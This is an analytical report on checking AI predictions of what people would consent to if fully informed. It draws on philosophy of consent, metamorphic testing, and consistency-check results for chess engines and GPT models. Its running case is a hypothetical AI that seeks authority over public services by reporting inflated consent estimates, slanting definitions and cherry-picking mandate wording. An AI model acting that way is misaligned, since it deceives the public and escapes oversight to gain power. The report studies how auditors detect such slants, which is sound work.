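# Consistency and Triangulation Checks on AI Predictions of What People Would Consent To

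## What a consent prediction claims, and why no answer key exists

A consent prediction estimates the probability that a person would consent to something under stated conditions, or the share of a population that would. Doctors make such predictions informally when a patient arrives unconscious, and political philosophers have long argued over whether, if they reasoned well, citizens would agree to live under a state. This report focuses on an advanced AI system that claims authority over people on the ground that they would consent to it if they were fully informed. Here, a mandate means the stated grant of authority, with its scope, its duration and the terms on which people can withdraw it. An estimator is any system or procedure that produces consent predictions.

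Most forecasts can eventually be checked against the outcome, as when a pollster's estimate is compared with the vote count. The correct answer used to score a prediction is its ground truth, and a single known answer is a label. Predictions of fully informed consent have no labels, so anyone who wants to test them has to rely on indirect signs: whether the estimate stays about the same when the question is reworded, whether estimates for individuals add up to the estimate for the population, whether the estimate changes sensibly when people learn more, and whether separately built estimators agree. How useful these signs are depends on what the prediction claims.

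Suppose an AI system proposes to administer a country's public services for twenty years, under an arrangement that a two-thirds vote can revoke. It reports that 64% of adults would consent if fully informed. Most of the terms in that report are vaguer than the number. "Public services" may or may not include the police, and "fully informed" leaves open which facts people would learn and from whom. The prediction also depends on the terms of withdrawal. Under the two-thirds rule, support could fall from 64% to 34% and the mandate would survive, because 66% against is just short of the threshold. Someone who would accept the same arrangement with a simple-majority exit might well refuse this one, so an estimate of consent to "AI administration" in general is not an estimate of consent to this mandate.

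### Actual, hypothetical and idealized consent

A person gives actual consent by doing something, such as signing, voting or saying yes, and this changes what other people may do to her. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with three cases in which nobody has actually consented. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. A traveller is about to step onto an unstable bridge and would accept being held back if he knew its condition. A citizen never agreed to the authority of the state but, according to the argument, would have if he had been rational.

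All three are cases of hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give under conditions that do not hold. The conditions differ a good deal. The patient only has to be awake and the traveller only needs one more fact, but the citizen would have to reason better than he does. Idealized consent is hypothetical consent under conditions better than the person's real ones, such as full information and time to reflect.

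In the running example, a referendum would record actual consent. A forecast of how adults would vote tomorrow, knowing only what they know now, concerns hypothetical consent without idealization. The AI's 64% concerns idealized consent, which can differ greatly from the other two. A poll that found 30% in favour would not contradict it, since the AI could reply that most opponents had misunderstood the proposal.

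The choice to privilege full information is open to dispute. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues against the common view that ignorance compromises a person's autonomy in deciding. The abstract of a talk, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, describes studies in which ordinary people counted consent as valid as long as the person had the capacity to decide autonomously, even if she did not make the decision rationally or authentically. If that is right, the uninformed 30% in the poll deserves more weight than the AI's reply gives it.

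### Where the idea of acting on extrapolated wishes comes from

In writing on AI, the usual starting point is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start from the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry of the same name describes the AI's task as predicting what an idealized version of us would want.

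Nick Bostrom took up the proposal ten years later in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The general approach is called indirect normativity. Pablo's wiki entry *Indirect normativity*, which cites Bostrom's book, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Another wiki entry, on the EA Forum, credits Bostrom with a "principle of epistemic deference", which holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

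None of this is a theory of consent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats extrapolated volition as an account of what is right, and separates that from the proposal about what an advanced AI should aim at. A consent prediction is narrower, covering only whether people would say yes to a particular arrangement with a particular party. For example, Fred may want the diamond very much and still not want anyone else to choose his boxes for the next twenty years.

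Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. Between humans, he thought, a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He held that different precautions apply to AI, but he still wanted the process to act more readily on an extrapolated "don't" than on an extrapolated "do this". Later in the same essay, he treated the detailed rules for this as guesses that programmers should probably not build in at the start. Under his original rules, twenty years of administration would need unusually predictable and widely shared support, because it is a very large "do this".

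### Three ways a label can be missing

There is no "little display built into the back of your neck", as Yudkowsky puts it, that shows a person's volition. The lack of one can mean several things, with different consequences for testing.

The simplest reason there is no answer key is that the answer has not been observed yet. If the country schedules a referendum on the mandate for March, a prediction made in January has no label until the votes are counted. In this case, checks on the prediction are a temporary substitute for people who must act before the result is known.

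A label can also be missing because the question concerns conditions that will never occur. The 64% describes an electorate in which every adult is fully informed, and no country will ever have one. The question may still be definite if "fully informed" means having a particular dossier, a set number of hours to study it, and a chance to question critics of the plan. Each adult would presumably reach a yes or a no after that procedure, even though most will never go through it. A government could run it with a few hundred volunteers to get their labels and some evidence about everyone else. The patient who never wakes is a smaller case of the same problem, and statistical tools called patient preference predictors try to estimate her answer.

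The remaining possibility is that the question has no single answer. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could reply, and they might turn him into any of several different people, who would write different code. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Spread is not a problem for a consent prediction, which is a probability and can be correctly given as 30%. He uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she did not. An adult is muddled if she would resent the AI's administration once it began and would also resent its absence if the country turned it down. It is hard to see what fact could make "she would consent"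 true of her.

The method of extrapolation can introduce the same indeterminacy. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and this doesn't worry him as long as the result is a nice place to live. But it is a problem for a voter trying to decide whether 64% is correct. If one acceptable way of informing people would produce a majority and another would not, there is no single correct number to estimate.

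A consistency check compares an estimator's answers with a relation that the true answers must satisfy, so this case, which has no true answer, differs in kind from the other two. Suppose the estimator predicts that 64% would consent and, in reply to a separate question, that 45% would refuse. The true shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the answers is wrong, and finding this out requires no label. The same reasoning works for both the March referendum and the imaginary informed electorate. It fails here because there is no true share. A contradiction is still a defect, but removing it brings the answers no closer to any fact. Someone would first have to decide what "fully informed" means. That decision would make the question an ordinary counterfactual one, but it might also determine the answer.

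Indeterminacy can also be partial. If half of all adults would consent after any reasonable process of informing them, 20% would refuse after any such process, and the answers of the other 30% would depend on the process used, then the facts support only a range of 50% to 80%. An estimator that reports 64% is more precise than the facts justify, even if its answers are perfectly consistent.

### When the estimator stands to gain

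In the running example, the AI decides what "fully informed" means, produces the estimate, and receives the authority. A pollster with a stake in the result can still be proved wrong by the vote count, but there is no count to check the AI's estimate against. This removes the usual penalty for error, and the AI's stake pushes its errors in one direction. A slant is a systematic shift of predictions toward the answer that favours some party, and it need not be large to matter. A slant of fifteen points turns a true 49% into a reported 64%. The AI would not have to lie to produce most of that shift. A slightly generous summary of the benefits and a convenient definition of "informed" could together be enough, even if each was defensible.

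Yudkowsky thought one should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people are bad at extrapolating and have an evolved tendency to interfere with others "for their own good". An AI might be free of both failings, but outsiders would have trouble confirming it. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines taking advice on what a superintelligence should do, and proposes deleting the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. An AI's prediction that people would consent to be administered by that same AI still names the adviser.

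Bostrom's principle of deference does not remove the problem. It gives a reason to trust what a superintelligence believes, but the public receives only what the system reports, and a conflict of interest can make the two differ. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why the difference would be hard to detect from outside. Legislatures can delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Delegating to a far more capable agent risks reversing this relationship, since the agent understands the people it serves much better than they understand it. This also weakens the revocation clause in the example, because voters can use the two-thirds exit only if they can tell when they have reason to.

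Rost also borrows the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give even an honest expert the right to rule. Estlund calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy."

### An accurate prediction and a valid mandate

Even if the conflict of interest does no damage and the 64% is correct, it is unclear what the AI may do based on that prediction. The classic objection comes from *The Original Position* (Dworkin, 1973), which criticizes John Rawls's defense of principles of justice. Rawls had argued that rational people would choose these principles if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual agreement is a reason in its own right, and it can bind someone who misjudged his interests in making it. A hypothetical agreement only indicates the reasons the person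 would have had for agreeing.

Two of Dworkin's examples apply here. In the first, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, and one of them says that everyone would have agreed beforehand to throw such a hand in. Dworkin takes this to mean that throwing it in is fair. The agreement nobody made adds nothing to that argument. In the second, a man who does not know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. He learns its value on Tuesday, and a court cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have accepted that price earlier. Similarly, if a citizen never agreed to the AI's administration and turns against it in its fifth year, the fact that she would have agreed at the outset does not commit her now.

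Dworkin did make an exception for the unconscious patient. If the patient would have consented at that moment and in those circumstances, he loses nothing by not being asked. This exception hardly helps the AI, since the adults in the example are awake and anyone can ask them.

Enoch accepts much of this but still thinks that hypothetical consent can matter. He first answers a more formal version of the worry, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. If authority holds in virtue of hypothetical consent, and people would consent in virtue of certain reasons (better hospitals, say), then the authority holds in virtue of those reasons, and the consent seems to add nothing. Enoch replies that the last step does not follow. Solubility depends on underlying physical structure, yet "it dissolves in water" can be the best explanation of a biological fact when several different structures would have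 had the same effect. Likewise, a patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, and what makes the treatment permissible may be that she would accept it, for whatever reason. He adds that this reply works better for conditions like "had he been well informed" than for "had he been rational", which already brings in the reasons. The reply therefore suits the AI's claim fairly well, since that claim's only condition is about information.

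Hypothetical consent does worse on Enoch's next test, which is whether it serves the purposes for which we wanted actual consent. Enoch finds two concerns behind actual consent. One is nonalienation, a person's interest in not having to live against her own deep commitments. He compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion, a Christian Scientist on religious grounds and another patient out of a fear of needles that he does not identify with. Treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, and hypothetical consent can reflect that difference if it is defined under conditions that bring out what people really stand behind. The other concern is sovereignty, a person's claim to have the last word. If Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but the decision was his, regardless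 of what he would have decided under other conditions.

He argues that political authority is centrally about sovereignty. A dictatorship that suited everyone's deep commitments would have something in its favour but would still be a dictatorship, and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority "hopeless". One can resist that verdict by giving nonalienation more weight in politics than he does. Even then, the AI itself predicts that 36% of adults would refuse with full information, so they give no hypothetical consent to appeal to. The forecast also can't bind them the way a lost referendum can, because it gives them no vote.

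*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) starts from the observation that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. Actual consent given in a referendum after years of one-sided publicity, for example, would deserve some suspicion. But whether a prediction is accurate and whether the AI has authority are separate questions. The predicted 64% could be exactly right while the AI has no authority at all. The country could also approve the mandate with 52% in a fair vote, which would confer authority regardless of how good the prediction was. An accurate prediction can provide evidence, for example that the proposal is worth explaining to people and putting to a vote.

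## How a consistency check finds errors without knowing the right answer

The contradictory predictions of 64% consent and 45% refusal add up to 109% instead of 100%, so their errors must total at least nine points, and at least one prediction must be off by 4.5 points or more. The arithmetic doesn't show which one. The 64% may be exactly right and the 45% nine points too high, or the other way round.

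Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this reasoning into a general form. Write f for the estimator, x₁ to xₙ for a group of questions, and y₁ to yₙ for their true answers, which nobody knows. The tester needs two relations that a person can verify: P, which holds among the questions, and Q, which must hold among the true answers whenever P holds among the questions. The estimator is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for every group of questions,

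P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the questions satisfy P and the estimator's answers break Q, those answers cannot all be true. One of their examples is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whatever Argentina's real chances, the model should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. A single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent on all possible inputs is usually infeasible. The scheme assumes that true answers exist, and for some voters they may not.

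### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers had faced this problem long before. They call any means of telling whether a program's output is correct an "oracle", and many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed making new tests out of tests that the program seems to have passed. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from c to a in a large network has length 34. Checking that directly would mean solving the problem again. But if the network has no one-way links, the tester can ask the program for the shortest route from a to c, which must also have length 34.

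The method is meant to find faults behind answers that appear correct. In another of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but a fault makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. The program correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but it misses the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, when the tester searches for them.

Reversing the route reveals a fault only if the program errs differently in each direction and so returns two different lengths, as Chen and colleagues expect it to. A program that doubled every distance would return the same wrong length both ways and pass. Similarly, a bias that adds fifteen points to every prediction of consent and subtracts fifteen from every prediction of refusal would pass a check on the sum of the two predictions, because the sum does not change.

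Engineers still use the technique. *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (2026) applies it to tests of user-interface components. According to *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), a violation makes a fault highly probable, but a program with no violations may still have faults.

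### Hard and soft checks

*Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (Saha, 2020) uses a definition in which the relation is a necessary property of the system, so a violation should prove a fault. In practice, a violation makes a fault only "highly probable", because people choose the relations and can choose one that does not hold for every input. Somebody then has to find out whether the program or the relation is at fault, which is the subject of *Bug or not Bug?* (2023).

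A test method is sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete if it finds every error there is. Hard checks, which rest on relations that always hold among the true answers, are sound. Fluri and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to these and accept that they will find fewer errors. Soft checks, which rest on relations that usually hold, can find errors that hard checks cannot, but a person has to examine each violation to decide whether it is a real error.

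A small change in the question can determine whether a consistency check is hard or soft. Fluri and colleagues tested whether a language model's judgment of a defendant moves the right way when the criminal record gets worse. Earlier work had asked for the probability that the defendant would reoffend. That question supports only a soft check, because it is conceivable, though unlikely, that past some point an extra crime lowers the true probability. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked whether the defendant should get bail. This question supports a hard check, because a judge who would release a defendant only if he had committed an additional crime is unfair on any view.

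Rewording a question provides a strict consistency check only if both versions mean the same thing, because only then must their answers match. The researchers had language models write many of their paraphrases and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that some may describe slightly different events.

### What the 2023 study found in chess

Chess suited their purpose because programs already played far better than people, who can judge who won a game but often not whether a particular evaluation was correct. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four relations:

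- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should leave the score unchanged.
- Exchanging the White and Black set-ups should leave it unchanged too.
- When only one legal move exists, playing it should not alter the expected result.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should not alter it either, apart from a small drift that the researchers did not count as failure.

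The first check used 200,000 artificial positions, and each of the others used 400,000 positions from a database of games. The table gives the share of tests in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount.

| Relation | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
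| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchanged colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela had more chances to fail in the first row, which records the largest gap across seven transformations of each board. Leela was nearly always consistent to within a quarter of a point, but on rare occasions it was very inconsistent. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

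When the researchers let Leela examine eight times as many positions before scoring, failures on the recommended-move check fell, but only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. They also tested two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, adjusted to play about as well as Leela. The version with a hand-written scoring formula needed far more search to reach that strength, but it produced fewer large gaps than the version with a neural network. Engines of similar strength can evidently differ in consistency. Showing whether consistent predictors tend to be accurate would take a different kind of evidence.

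### Forecasts and court decisions

The second set of experiments is closer to consent prediction, since language models had to give probabilities that nobody could yet score. The March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants, which tested four kinds of consistency. For negation, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one. For paraphrase, four phrasings of a question should get the same answer. For monotonicity, forecasts of a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, should never move in the other direction over successive years. For Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A).

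Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Share of strong violations | Negation | Paraphrase | Monotonicity | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks because it uses a different scale. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap just over 0.04 counts as strong, while a negation pair has to miss by more than 0.2. GPT-4's lack of progress on that check is still striking given its large gains on the other three.

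Some of these violations came from simple mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo often misread the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event. Chance variation explains only part of the inconsistency. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered the identical question four times, about 6% of the tests showed a strong violation, compared with roughly 30% for paraphrases.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent through prompting. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and consider both, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. They call this a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve the rest. It is indeed small, since all three rates fell when they repeated the exercise with more randomness in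 the model's output.

The study ended with two legal experiments. In the one on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 1,560 real defendants and ten altered versions of each, five with a better record and five with a worse one. For 78 defendants (5%), its decision became harsher when the record was better or more lenient when it was worse. Ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". The researchers suggest that the model had so few features to consider for each defendant that it could apply simple rules, which are easy to follow consistently whether or not they are good law.

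The other experiment used a smaller model that predicts whether a court would find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact in the case file changed the prediction only when it was already near 50%. The researchers then looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that one. This overturned half of the "no violation" predictions, compared with 7% of the "violation" predictions.

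### What a clean record proves

Every model in the study had violations, but a more capable estimator might have none. Suppose an auditor draws n test questions at random from a pool and finds no violations. If the true violation rate in the pool is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than about 3/n. If 300 tests turn up no violations, the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

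The bound covers only the pool from which the questions were drawn. If every question concerned the wording of mandates over hospitals, 300 passes don't show how the estimator would do on mandates over the police, or on checks other than rewording. Similarly, 300 phrasings of a single mandate are not 300 independent tests of how well an estimator understands mandates in general. A new version of the estimator would need new tests.

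Even when failures are rare, someone may be able to find them by searching deliberately. Fluri and colleagues compared random search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most inconsistent boards from each generation, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. They tested 50,000 boards with each method and had Leela search more deeply than in the main tests. Random search found gaps above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards, while the first run of the algorithm found them on 0.09%, which is the ninefold gain the researchers report. The algorithm found fewer of the smallest gaps because it selected for large ones.

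Random search found no gap above 1.0, which by the 3/n rule puts the rate of such gaps in the pool below 0.006%. One run of the genetic algorithm did find one. The two results are compatible because the bound applies to random sampling, whereas the algorithm was searching for large gaps. An AI that drafts its own mandate would not be choosing its wording at random either. It could settle, deliberately or through ordinary optimization, on the wording for which its estimate is most inflated. An auditor therefore has reason to search adversarially. The human rights experiment suggests that this search would be much more productive with access to the estimator's internals, which the AI's owner controls.

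An estimator can pass all of these checks even if it uses no information about what people would consent to. For example, one that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question passes every negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule check.

### Separate instances and outside questions

If an auditor asks in one conversation what share of adults would consent and then what share would not, the estimator can subtract its first answer from 100%, so passing the check shows only that it can do arithmetic. Fluri and colleagues put their questions to parallel instances of the model so that no answer could influence another. For consent predictions, the instances should share no memory or log, and the auditor should mix linked questions with unrelated ones so that the link is hard to spot.

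This precaution relies on the hope that lying consistently is harder than reporting honestly, because separate copies have to tell the same lie without consulting each other. Fluri and colleagues describe that as an assumption. It is most plausible for lies improvised for each question. If a slant follows a simple rule, every copy can apply that rule without consultation. The negation prompt also made GPT-4 more consistent despite the separation. GPT-4 answered each question alone, but the instruction led every copy to reconstruct the missing half of the pair.

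GPT-4 wrote many of the questions used to test it. Fluri and colleagues think the measured violation rates are probably too low as a result, because a model may do better on questions like those it would generate itself. They conclude that a failure on a self-written test still counts, but a pass may only reflect familiarity with the questions.

An owner who wants the mandate can also try out many questions and publish only those that went well, or train the estimator on a known list of checks until it passes them. Someone else should therefore write the questions and keep them unpublished until the test is over.

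### What a check has to assume about consent

Most of these experiments tested relations that follow from the rules of chess or probability, which nobody disputes. Some checks on consent predictions can also use the rules of probability. "She would consent to this mandate" and "she would refuse this mandate" cannot both be true under the same conditions, and the probability that she would consent and later regret it cannot exceed the probability that she would consent. These checks are hard, meaning that predictions that fail them cannot all be correct.

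A check runs into difficulty when it applies logic to what a person consents to. Whatever a true statement implies is also true. If the AI will run all public services, and the police are a public service, then the AI will run the police. But consenting to something does not automatically mean consenting to everything it implies. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observes in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people consent to a proposal under some description, and that their consent need not extend to its logical implications, causal consequences or more specific aspects. A patient may agree to a genetic test without having agreed to receive bad news.

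In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill discusses Alder Hey, a British hospital where some parents consented to the removal of tissue from their children and later objected that they had not consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill writes, "As a point of logic the parents were right."

A consent version of the World Cup check could find an error where there is none. Running all public services includes running the police, so under this check an estimator would be wrong to predict that 64% of adults would consent to AI running all public services but only 40% to AI running the police alone. Both figures could be right. Some adults might accept the whole package without noticing that it includes the police, which is O'Neill's case. Others might notice and put up with an AI police force for the sake of better hospitals, while refusing it on its own.

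Full information could remove the first group if the voters' dossier states plainly that the police are included. But no dossier could state every implication, because, as O'Neill points out, one can always add more detail to a description. The second group would remain however much its members knew. So the relation that was hard for football is at best soft for consent.

Consent is narrow in other ways too. In an example from *Permissive consent*, a train passenger who lets a stranger take the seat beside her has not thereby let anyone else take it, or let the stranger borrow her newspaper. A check that treats consent to one AI system as consent to its successor would need an argument that people do not care about the difference. *Not What I Agreed To* goes further and holds that when someone agrees to one act and a distinct act occurs, she has not agreed to the second, even defectively.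 Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, defends a contrastive model of consent claims. On such a model, a citizen might consent to the AI's administration as opposed to a collapse of public services, but not as opposed to the present government. Two questions that suggest different alternatives could then properly get different answers.

Testers can still use plausible premises. For instance, anyone who would accept a mandate that takes a two-thirds vote to revoke would presumably also accept one that a simple majority can revoke. This is probably true of most people, but a voter who worries about control of the hospitals changing every few years may prefer the stricter rule. If an estimator predicts that 64% of people would accept the two-thirds version and 58% would accept the simple-majority version, the auditor has reason to demand an explanation but no proof of a mistake.

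The auditor and the owner should agree on such premises before the test. Otherwise, an owner whose estimator fails can always say that consent is unusual and the premise was wrong, and sometimes the owner will be right.

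## Stability when the same mandate is described differently

Description invariance is the requirement that support for a mandate should not depend on how the mandate is worded. If d and d′ describe the same mandate, and the conditions of consent are the same, an estimator f should give f(d) = f(d′), apart from chance variation.

For the twenty-year mandate over public services, the auditor asks one copy of the estimator what share of fully informed adults would consent to "delegating decisions, revocable by a two-thirds vote", and it returns 71%. Another copy, asked the same about "losing decisions unless two-thirds vote to recover them", returns 52%. Under either wording, the AI stays in charge until two-thirds of voters remove it. If each copy gives nearly the same figure whenever the auditor repeats its question, random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

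If there is one true share, at least one of the two answers is wrong by 9.5 points or more, and both could be wrong in the same direction. If the true share is 45%, for example, the answers of 71% and 52% are too high by 26 and 7 points. The auditor also can't assume that "losing" is the slanted word because it sounds harsher. "Delegating" may be too mild, since a person who delegates a decision can usually take it back on her own.

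Averaging the two answers gives 61.5%, which is correct only if the two wordings shift the estimate equally far in opposite directions. If "delegating" is neutral and "losing" lowers the estimate by 19 points, the true share is 71% and the average is 9.5 points too low. If both answers were off by 15 points in the same direction, the average would be too. The average also depends on which wordings are included. Five favorable wordings at 71% and one unfavorable wording at 52% average almost 68%. An owner who publishes only the average also hides the gap between the answers, which was the reason to doubt the estimator.

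### People's own answers depend on the wording

The main difficulty with this check is that real people fail it. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 read the same problem described in terms of deaths, and 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as "400 people will die".

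An accurate predictor of those answers would predict 72% for one version and 22% for the other. An estimator that predicted 47% both times would pass the invariance check and be wrong by 25 points on each. Predictions of what people would say therefore need not satisfy description invariance. For example, a referendum forecast should change with the wording of the ballot if voters' answers do.

The case for invariance is stronger when the prediction concerns idealized consent. A fully informed adult knows that both wordings describe the same arrangement, so she seems to have no reason to accept it under one and refuse it under the other. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If the relative heights of two peaks seem to change as a traveller moves, some of her impressions must be wrong, even if she cannot learn the true heights. Tversky and Kahneman also think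 that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, so the auditor is applying a standard they would accept themselves.

More information would remove the effect in some cases but not in others. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73% of 150 respondents picked two gambles that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the two that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When a new group saw the pairs already added up, all 86 people chose the second, which is plainly better. Seeing that the two versions are equivalent does not settle the disease problem, because people still have to give up one of their preferences, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which. They also note that choices can't be checked against an objective standard, as estimates of a mountain's height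 can.

A voter could be in the same position after reading both descriptions of the mandate. If many would be, there may be no single true share, which may partly explain the gap between 71% and 52%. The auditor can avoid this by fixing what the informed adult reads, such as a dossier that contains both descriptions and a full statement of the terms. The wording of the auditor's question then only identifies the mandate for the estimator, and the check is strict. This also works for actual consent, because once the ballot text is fixed, an auditor can ask about that ballot in several ways and expect the same answer.

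Saying that people are easily swayed by framing is not enough to excuse a 19-point gap, because an estimator that learned from hypothetical surveys might predict a large framing effect where real decisions show almost none. In an early experiment with hypothetical choices about organ donation, 42% of participants said they would register as donors when they had to opt in, compared with 79% when they had to answer yes or no. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) repeated the comparison with 1,043 Massachusetts residents who could change their real donor status. Among the 377 who were not yet registered, registration was two to four points lower with the yes/no question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to reliably detect an effect of less than about 14 points, but records from California,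 New York and Hawaii, which had all changed their forms, also gave a combined effect close to zero.

### When two descriptions present the same mandate

The check also needs a way to decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. An auditor could give each one to a separate group of readers and ask them to write down the mandate's scope, duration and terms of withdrawal. If readers who saw "delegating" wrote that the government could take back individual decisions, and readers who saw "losing" did not, the descriptions would not be equivalent, and the estimator could be right to make different predictions for them.

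Changing the default can change the mandate itself. A mandate that begins unless a majority objects has different terms from one that begins only if a majority approves, because people who stay silent help the AI in the first case and hinder it in the second. The estimator may properly give different answers for the two. But sometimes the default is only a feature of the form, as when "I consent" is already ticked and every adult has to confirm or change it. If everyone studies the proposal before answering, the tick should make no difference.

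It is less clear whether a prediction should change with who proposes the mandate. The same terms could come from parliament or from the company that owns the AI. An ordinary voter may reasonably take the company's name as a warning about what the terms leave out. With full information, she would already know what they leave out and would not need the warning. She might still object on principle to a party writing the terms of its own authority, and the idealization does not rule this out. A prediction that changes with the proposer is therefore weak evidence of error at best. Varying the proposer also requires at least one of the two descriptions to be false, so the auditor would do better to name the real proposer in both.

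Changing which risk comes first is closer to pure rewording. Suppose two versions contain the same sentences, but one starts with the risk of surveillance and the other with the risk of hospital computers failing. Real readers may assume that the first risk is more serious. A fully informed adult would already know how serious each risk is, so it is an error if the estimator's answer changes with the order.

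### Consent, refusal and silence

A common way to reword a question is to ask about its opposite. This works for an event that either happens or doesn't, but a person asked to consent can also decline to answer.

The Dutch organ donor register shows how much this matters. It has held an entry for every adult since July 2021. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report the position in January 2026:

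| Entry in the register | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 34% |
| No | 31% |
| No objection (the person did not respond) | 24% |
| Left to next of kin or another named person | 11% |

Yes (34%) and no (31%) add up to 65%, and an estimator that had predicted exactly those two figures would have been right. Consent, refusal and everything else must together add up to 100%. Without a figure for "everything else", the auditor can object only when consent and refusal together exceed 100%, as the earlier predictions of 64% and 45% did. The wording of the opposite question also matters, because the answer to "What share would refuse?" is 31% here, while the answer to "What share would not say yes?" is 66%.

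When some people give no answer, an owner can also choose which figure to emphasise. Support for donation in the Netherlands is 34% if only a yes counts and 58% if "no objection" counts too. Relatives do not seem to treat "no objection" as equivalent to a yes. Jansen and colleagues found that families declined donation in more than half of the "no objection" cases, although a family's decision is weak evidence of what the dead person wanted. Kessler and Roth asked survey participants what the next of kin should do when someone had not registered. If the person had left an opt-in box blank, 38.1% favoured donating the organs, compared with 26.7% if the person had selected "no". A consent prediction should therefore give separate figures for yes, no and no answer, and the mandate should state in advance how to count people who gave no answer.

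### How language models respond to wording

Language models are an obvious choice of estimator, but in 2023 GPT-4 gave strongly conflicting forecasts for about one in eight sets of paraphrased questions. Later work has examined surveys and moral judgments, which are closer to consent than forecasts are.

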